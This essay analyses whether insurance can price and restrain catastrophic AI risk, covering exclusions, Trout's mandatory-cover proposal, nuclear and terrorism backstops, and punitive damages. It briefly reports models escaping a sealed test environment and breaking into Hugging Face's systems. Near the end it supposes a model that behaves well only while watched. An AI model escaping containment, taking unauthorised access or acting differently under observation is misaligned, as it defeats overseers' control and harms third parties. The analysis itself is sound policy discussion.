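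If these accounts are right, insurers still cover a good deal of correlated AI risk without pricing it, much as property insurers did with malware before NotPetya. The immediate problem is then the reverse of the one the sceptics predict. Insurers may respond to the first large loss by excluding the remaining risk, roughly as happened in cyber.

CSIS presents a bleaker picture, using a table that the Geneva Association adapted from work by Aon. The table lists 14 AI risks against eight kinds of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But many of those 90 would be excluded even without AI. A product liability policy, for example, isn't meant to cover discrimination in hiring. A business mainly needs to know whether some policy covers each risk, and in the same table employment policies cover claims over AI hiring tools and cyber policies cover AI-related privacy breaches.

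### Why insurers exclude it

An insurer might exclude AI because it fears a single event that hits thousands of customers, because it cannot estimate the odds of a loss, or because it expects a stream of ordinary lawsuits. Only the first reason directly supports the argument that AI losses will be too correlated to insure, and the public evidence fits the other two at least as well.

More than 700 US lawsuits between 2020 and 2025 involved generative AI, and annual filings rose 137% in the last year of that period, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. Many of these cases have little to do with the deployers whose policies insurers are rewriting. RAND examined a smaller database of 249 generative AI lawsuits, and 60% were about intellectual property or the way developers had trained their models. Of 713 public incidents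 involving generative AI, 84% concerned misinformation and deepfakes. Most of these lawsuits and incidents involve separate wrongs rather than a single fault that harms thousands of businesses.

Insurers also lack data. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 market participants found that most answers reflected opinion rather than data, partly because insurers often don't know whether a customer uses AI. Modeling firms have started to work on the problem. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, which Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum wrote for CyberCube, sorts possible AI catastrophes into six families of events.

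Berkley's exclusion applies to a single small claim as well as to thousands of simultaneous ones. An insurer that worried only about accumulation could keep covering isolated mistakes and exclude events that affect many businesses at once. Chubb has reportedly done something like this by excluding "widespread" AI incidents. If so, its exclusion is much better evidence than Berkley's that insurers fear correlation.

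Exclusions can also lead to a separate product. Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer who has advised insurers on AI exclusions, says that insurers once removed cyber losses from ordinary policies and created a new kind of policy for them, and are now following "that same playbook". Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that explicit AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did, and that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Such growth would not refute the sceptics, since the cyber market grew while insurers excluded or capped much of the worst damage.

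CSIS argues that broad exclusions could slow the adoption of AI, because many businesses treat an activity they cannot insure as if it were forbidden. That would be a crude form of safety regulation, since careful deployers would lose cover along with careless ones. The effect may also be weaker than CSIS fears, as businesses kept using computers after ISO began excluding digital losses from general liability policies in the 2000s.

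### How the Geneva Association scores generative AI

In October 2025 the Geneva Association assessed generative AI against Berliner's nine criteria for an insurable risk, drawing on a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries. It judged that generative AI violated three criteria, faced significant challenges on five and satisfied one. CSIS reproduces the scores but describes them inconsistently. It twice lists maximum possible loss and information asymmetry among the violated criteria, but names the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in the other.

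Neither version lists a failure on randomness, the criterion that includes independence between losses. CSIS discusses correlation under maximum possible loss, reasoning that one defect could produce claims from thousands of customers. Judging by the scores, the industry's own research body considers generative AI hard to insure but gives correlation no special weight. The failure on information asymmetry better supports Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint that insurers cannot tell careful customers from careless ones.

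CSIS argues that AI losses have no stable average, citing amounts from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. It attributes all the losses it lists to AI systems that confidently generate false content. But the settlement was over pirated books that Anthropic had used in training, and another loss on the list, $25 million at the engineering firm Arup, came from a deepfake fraud. Insurers could cover such different losses under separate policies, each with a narrower range of claims.

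### The cover that developers can buy

The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, which arranged the cover, said the industry did not yet have enough capacity for AI model providers. Merck's property policies had limits of $1.75 billion in 2017, nearly six times as much. Insurers evidently have the money to sell one company a larger policy, so their reluctance needs another explanation.

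Unknown odds and accumulation are more likely reasons for insurers' reluctance to cover AI developers than the possible size of a catastrophe alone, because the policy limit caps what the insurer owes. Losses could accumulate because a fault that leads to a claim from OpenAI could also lead to claims from thousands of its customers, some of them with the same insurers.

Contracts shift much of the cost of a shared fault from the developer to its customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees that customer paid over the previous twelve months, and CSIS says other developers offer comparable terms. Developers protect customers against some intellectual property claims, but a customer that loses far more than its fees because of a defective model must bear most of the loss or pass it to its own insurer. That insurer has little power to inspect the model,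 just as insurers had little power to inspect M.E.Doc, which their customers ran.

The limit does not bind anyone who did not sign the contract. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company that had no contract with OpenAI.

Anthropic warned of insurance limits in the prospectus for its share sale, which it filed on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) paraphrases the warning: after a severe AI incident, a single insurer or even the whole industry might lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover the harm. The loss might be too large for insurers, or they might be unable to assess it, and Anthropic did not say which. Anthropic also disclosed that insurance had not fully paid for its copyright settlement, according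 to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

Companies write such warnings partly for legal protection, since investors who lose money may sue over an undisclosed risk. Anthropic's list of risks ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026), and included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls these filings mostly boilerplate but thinks Anthropic played down the danger (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Anthropic's warning is consistent with the sceptics' case, but it adds little evidence about how much insurers would pay.

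OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent company. Unless it buys reinsurance, a captive brings in no outside insurer with a financial reason to demand precautions.

Ordinary insurance may be too small to influence these developers in any case. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, more than 400 times OpenAI's reported cover of $300 million. A catastrophe could cost a developer that rich far more than a policy of that size would pay, so the policy hardly weakens its reasons to be careful. The policy also gives the insurer little leverage, because a developer that disliked the conditions could afford to go uninsured.

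## The case that insurance can still restrain catastrophic AI risk

Trout proposes a law requiring AI developers to hold insurance. Even a developer rich enough to go uninsured would then have to meet an insurer's conditions. He agrees with the sceptics that insurers, left alone, will exclude AI catastrophes or sell very little cover for them. But he argues that an insurer exposed to a ruinous loss works much harder to prevent it than to prevent everyday losses, so governments should make sure that some insurer is exposed.

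In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) discloses that he works for AIUC, the start-up that sells AI insurance. He says he finished the research before joining and that the company did not pay for it.

An insurer entering a new market usually sells small policies, waits for claims and then adjusts its prices. It can't do that when the first loss might bankrupt it, so it has to work out in advance how the accident could happen, inspect the customer and insist on precautions. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. He concedes that pooling does little for such risks, but his argument is that fear of one very large claim makes the insurer careful.

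Trout also thinks AI developers have unusually weak reasons to take care on their own. They are racing for market share, and any safety research one of them pays for also benefits its rivals. A disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 damaged the reputation of the whole American nuclear industry. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident about rare dangers. An insurer doesn't care which developer wins the race, so Trout expects it to judge the danger more soberly.

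### Required cover for a few developers

Start-ups such as AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch already compete to insure AI risks, but not catastrophic ones. CSIS reports that specialist AI policies, including those from established insurers, cover at most $25–50 million per customer.

Trout wants governments to require only the few companies building the most advanced models to buy insurance against named catastrophes. The policies would have limits of about $2 billion or more and could not exclude the failure of critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He contrasts this with a mandate that makes thousands of businesses buy $100 million of general AI cover. Under that mandate, insurers would compete for business, spend little on each customer and exclude the catastrophes if the law let them.

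Developers could not meet the requirement through a captive, the kind of in-house insurer that Google and Microsoft already have, because a captive is controlled by the company it insures.

Trout expects, from conversations with insurers, that the ordinary market will fail well before $2 billion, probably past $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they refused, the state could force insurers to share the risk through a joint underwriting association, at higher premiums. Either body would probably be the only seller, so it could pay for safety research without benefiting a competitor.

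A mutual also has weaknesses. Five developers insuring one another bring in no outside money unless the mutual buys reinsurance, and their failures may share a cause. The members would also vote on their own standards. Trout argues that no single member would control the board. That protects against one reckless company, but not against members who all prefer lax rules. He admits that where courts judge carelessness by industry practice, a monopoly insurer can hold down claims by keeping that practice undemanding. This is one reason he favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless.

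### The record Trout relies on

Nuclear power is the main example. American Nuclear Insurers, a joint underwriting association, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge where it finds more risk. Its ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports. A 1981 study calculated that insurers' premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 years of operating a reactor. The government's estimate was one in 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

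That is impressive, but a premium includes a margin for uncertainty as well as a forecast of losses, so insurers who were merely unsure of the risk would also have charged a lot.

It is harder to show that nuclear insurers prevented accidents. The Three Mile Island accident happened while American Nuclear Insurers was covering the plant's liability. Afterwards, nuclear operators founded an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sells cover only to the institute's members. Serious incidents have since fallen by more than 90%. Trout gives insurers much of the credit, but a federal regulator with the power to close plants oversaw the industry throughout, and he acknowledges that the threat it posed helped the industry police itself.

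Trout also cites studies in which insurance for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies more careless, while insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks appeared to reduce harm. This fits his theory that insurers do most to reduce large losses. But a leaking tank usually contaminates one site and costs far less than $100 million, the minimum for a catastrophe under Trout's definition. The tank studies are better evidence for inspection and risk-based prices than for claims about national disasters.

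Insurers have a mixed record on pricing catastrophes, which Trout attributes to whether they had recognised the risk beforehand. Life insurers plan for epidemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns, and some that thought their policies excluded pandemics learned in court that they did not. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers commonly included terrorism in business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. They then withdrew cover or raised prices, and Chicago's O'Hare airport paid over 275 times as much per dollar of cover as before.

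Terrorism doesn't fit this explanation well. American insurers knew that terrorists bombed buildings, and earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but insurers barely reacted and still charged nothing for the risk. Recognising a type of risk therefore isn't enough if nobody imagines how large the losses could get. Trout recommends that insurers regularly work through disaster scenarios, which would help more with AI dangers that experts already describe than with those nobody has thought of.

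### Does a limited policy give enough incentive?

Even an insurer that prices a catastrophe perfectly counts only the losses it would have to pay. Suppose a safety measure costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The measure reduces society's expected losses by $500 million a year, ten times its cost. An insurer with a $1 billion policy limit saves only 0.5% of $1 billion, or $5 million a year, in expected claims, so it will not pay for the measure.

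The limit at which the insurer breaks even is the cost of the measure divided by the reduction in probability:

$50 million ÷ 0.005 = $10 billion

| Policy limit | Insurer's expected yearly saving | Worth $50 million? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 million | No |
| $2 billion (the minimum Trout suggests) | $10 million | No |
| $10 billion | $50 million | Break-even |
| $20 billion (the most Trout thinks one company could buy) | $100 million | Yes |

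A measure that had the same effect but cost $4 million would pass at every limit in the table. A limited policy therefore encourages cheap precautions but not expensive ones, even when those are well worth their cost to society.

Trout replies that safety effort probably changes little once the possible damage passes a certain level. A company determined to avoid a $2 billion loss may already be doing most of what it would do to avoid a $100 billion one. This is plausible for basic security and testing, but less so for a measure such as delaying a profitable model by six months. Trout does not estimate that level.

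The table also leaves out some of the insurer's motives. If a $2 billion claim would bankrupt an insurer, the insurer has reason to spend more on preventing the accident than it would save on average. If the accident became rare enough, the insurer might also be able to hold less capital, which would save it money every year.

The developer's own assets matter more. If courts held a developer liable for the whole $100 billion and it could pay, it would bear $99 billion beyond its $1 billion policy. The measure would cut its expected losses by $495 million a year, so it should buy the measure whatever its insurer thinks. A start-up with $3 billion to lose would save only $15 million a year and its insurer $5 million, which together is far less than the measure's $50 million cost.

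Using figures from 2025, Trout concluded that a shortage of assets was not the main problem at the largest developers. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. But if setting aside $80 billion would not change their behavior, a premium probably won't either, since $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year at 10% of the limit.

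Under Trout's plan, the insurer would get most of its power from the mandate. A developer that lost its cover could not legally operate, so the insurer could demand the $50 million measure without paying for it. A joint underwriting association might well do so. A mutual is owned by the developers it insures, and they would agree to the measure only if they expected to gain more than they spent. For a mutual with a $1 billion limit, the measure would break even if the accident would also cost members $9 billion in lost business as customers and regulators turned against AI. Trout's case for a mutual therefore depends heavily on developers' fear for their shared reputation.

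### Losses too large for private insurers

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose an "AI insurance stack", a set of shared tools that includes incident data, safety standards and disaster models. They think private insurers could pay for catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though doing so would strain them. For larger catastrophes, they expect governments to carry most of the loss.

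This threshold is a judgement about what insurers would be willing to cover. Insurers paid $32.5 billion after the September 2001 attacks, before adjusting for inflation, and the world's reinsurers now hold $800 billion. But that $800 billion also backs other risks, and an AI disaster could shrink it. Trout and colleagues point out that a collapse in the value of AI companies would hurt even insurers that had sold no AI cover, because they invest their premiums in the same markets.

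Catastrophe bonds could bring in more money from outside investors, who put up the full amount in advance. This makes the cover secure but expensive, and the bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Some people hope the bonds' prices would indicate how likely investors think an AI disaster is, but Trout and colleagues reply that investors know much less than developers do and that somebody would still have to assess the risk. Investors also like catastrophe bonds because hurricanes don't usually coincide with stock market crashes, but an AI disaster might coincide with one.

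Governments have shared extreme losses with private companies before. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 did so for American nuclear power, and Congress created a terrorism insurance programme in 2002 after insurers withdrew from that market. In Britain, insurers set up the reinsurer Pool Re with government support in 1993, after IRA bombings in the City of London.

| Scheme | Who pays first | Who pays next | Above that |
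|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson | Insurers, about $500 million | All nuclear operators together, about $13 billion, collected after the accident | Liability ends, and Congress decides on further compensation |
| US terrorism programme | Each insurer, up to 20% of its yearly premiums for the kinds of policy covered | The government pays 80% and the insurer 20%, until total losses reach $100 billion | Neither has to pay |
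| Pool Re | Each insurer, up to a fixed share | Pool Re, from premiums it has saved and reinsurance it has bought | The Treasury lends without limit, and Pool Re repays from later premiums |

The Price-Anderson Act comes closest to what Trout wants, because nuclear operators must help pay for one another's accidents and so have reason to watch one another. That incentive was not strong enough by itself, since Congress added this requirement in 1975 but operators set up their inspection body only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

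The nuclear model fits AI imperfectly. A reactor stays in one place, changes slowly and needs a federal licence, and the pattern of damage from a meltdown is fairly well understood. An AI developer can distribute a model to thousands of customers in a day and replace it within months, and the harm may involve a customer's mistake or a criminal's intent. Dozens of reactors share the second layer of nuclear cover. If five AI developers shared the same $13 billion, each would owe $2.6 billion, which the richest could afford but a start-up might not. A disaster that ruined confidence in the whole industry would also reduce the developers' ability to pay at the time they owed the money.

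A CSIS paper recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop on the Price-Anderson model and introduce it in stages, starting with a national database of AI incidents to supply the data that insurers lack. Elsewhere the paper describes the backstop as modelled on the federal terrorism insurance programme, which is a rather different proposal. Price-Anderson makes the industry that creates the danger pay billions before the public does, whereas the terrorism programme divides losses between insurers and taxpayers, neither of whom caused them.

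A government backstop can weaken the incentives it is meant to support. In the earlier example, the safety measure saved a rich developer an expected $495 million a year in liability above its $1 billion policy. If the government promised to pay that liability, or the law ended it, the developer would lose this incentive. The government could restore it by cutting the developer's premium by the same amount when the developer adopted the measure, but governments seldom price risk so closely. Trout notes that Price-Anderson and the terrorism programme both charge roughly flat rates, and he cites evidence that the terrorism programme made insurers less careful than similar schemes abroad did.

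Refusing to create a backstop doesn't remove this moral hazard, because developers may expect a rescue anyway if their industry becomes important enough to the economy. Trout and colleagues argue that an explicit promise at least lets the government demand, for example, premiums, better security or more openness in return. The government could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of AI models, which no private inspector could produce.

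### Punitive damages and rules set in advance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and co-author of the "insurance stack" paper, proposes using punitive damages to address risks too large to insure. When a developer causes a modest accident that could have been a catastrophe, courts would add damages based on the harm it risked. Suppose there is one $1 trillion disaster for every thousand modest accidents. Charging an extra $1 billion for each modest accident would make developers pay, on average, for the disaster as well.

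Under this approach, no one has to hold $1 trillion, but a near miss has to lead to a lawsuit and the court has to be able to estimate the odds. It also fits poorly with insurance, because many American states don't let insurers cover punitive damages. Trout and colleagues observe that limiting such damages would make developers easier to insure.

Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments set safety rules in advance. A regulator that knew about the $50 million measure could require it, because a regulator has no policy limit and can count the full $500 million benefit to society. Trout answers that regulators would also struggle to identify the right measures, since most of the expertise is inside the AI companies. He adds that insurers can revise their conditions faster than legislators can revise laws, but concedes that relying on insurers could keep governments from developing their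 own expertise.

Trout's own plan begins with a rule, since the state would decide in advance who must insure, against what and for how much. A government that adopted only this mandate would be asking a new insurer to do alone the work that nuclear insurers have always shared with a federal agency.

### Harm that no payout could follow

If AI caused human extinction, there would be nobody left to compensate and no insurer to pay. Both Trout and the "insurance stack" paper say that nobody can insure this risk. Trout suggests that a government could still charge developers a premium for it, which would work as a tax on dangerous activity and could fund safety work. The rate would be hard to set, though, because experts' estimates of the probability of extinction differ widely.

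Trout's other, indirect argument is that preventing smaller catastrophes should make extinction less likely, to the extent that they have the same causes. Some precautions would clearly do both. Better security against model theft could stop a criminal from using a stolen model for a costly cyber-attack or to make a biological weapon. Methods that keep a model from escaping its test environment could prevent an expensive break-in today and something much worse from a more capable model later.

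Preventing smaller losses does less to prevent the worst outcome when the two have different causes. If a developer trained a model to stop causing visible accidents, and the model learned to behave well only while people were watching, claims would fall and the insurer would cut the premium, but the danger of losing control of the model would remain. Smaller disasters also serve as warnings, so although preventing them is good, a long period without any could persuade insurers that the remaining risk was small.

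An insurer would not choose precautions for their effect on the risk of extinction. If it had to choose between halving the chance of a $1 billion claim and halving the chance of extinction, it would pay for the first, because only the first saves it money.
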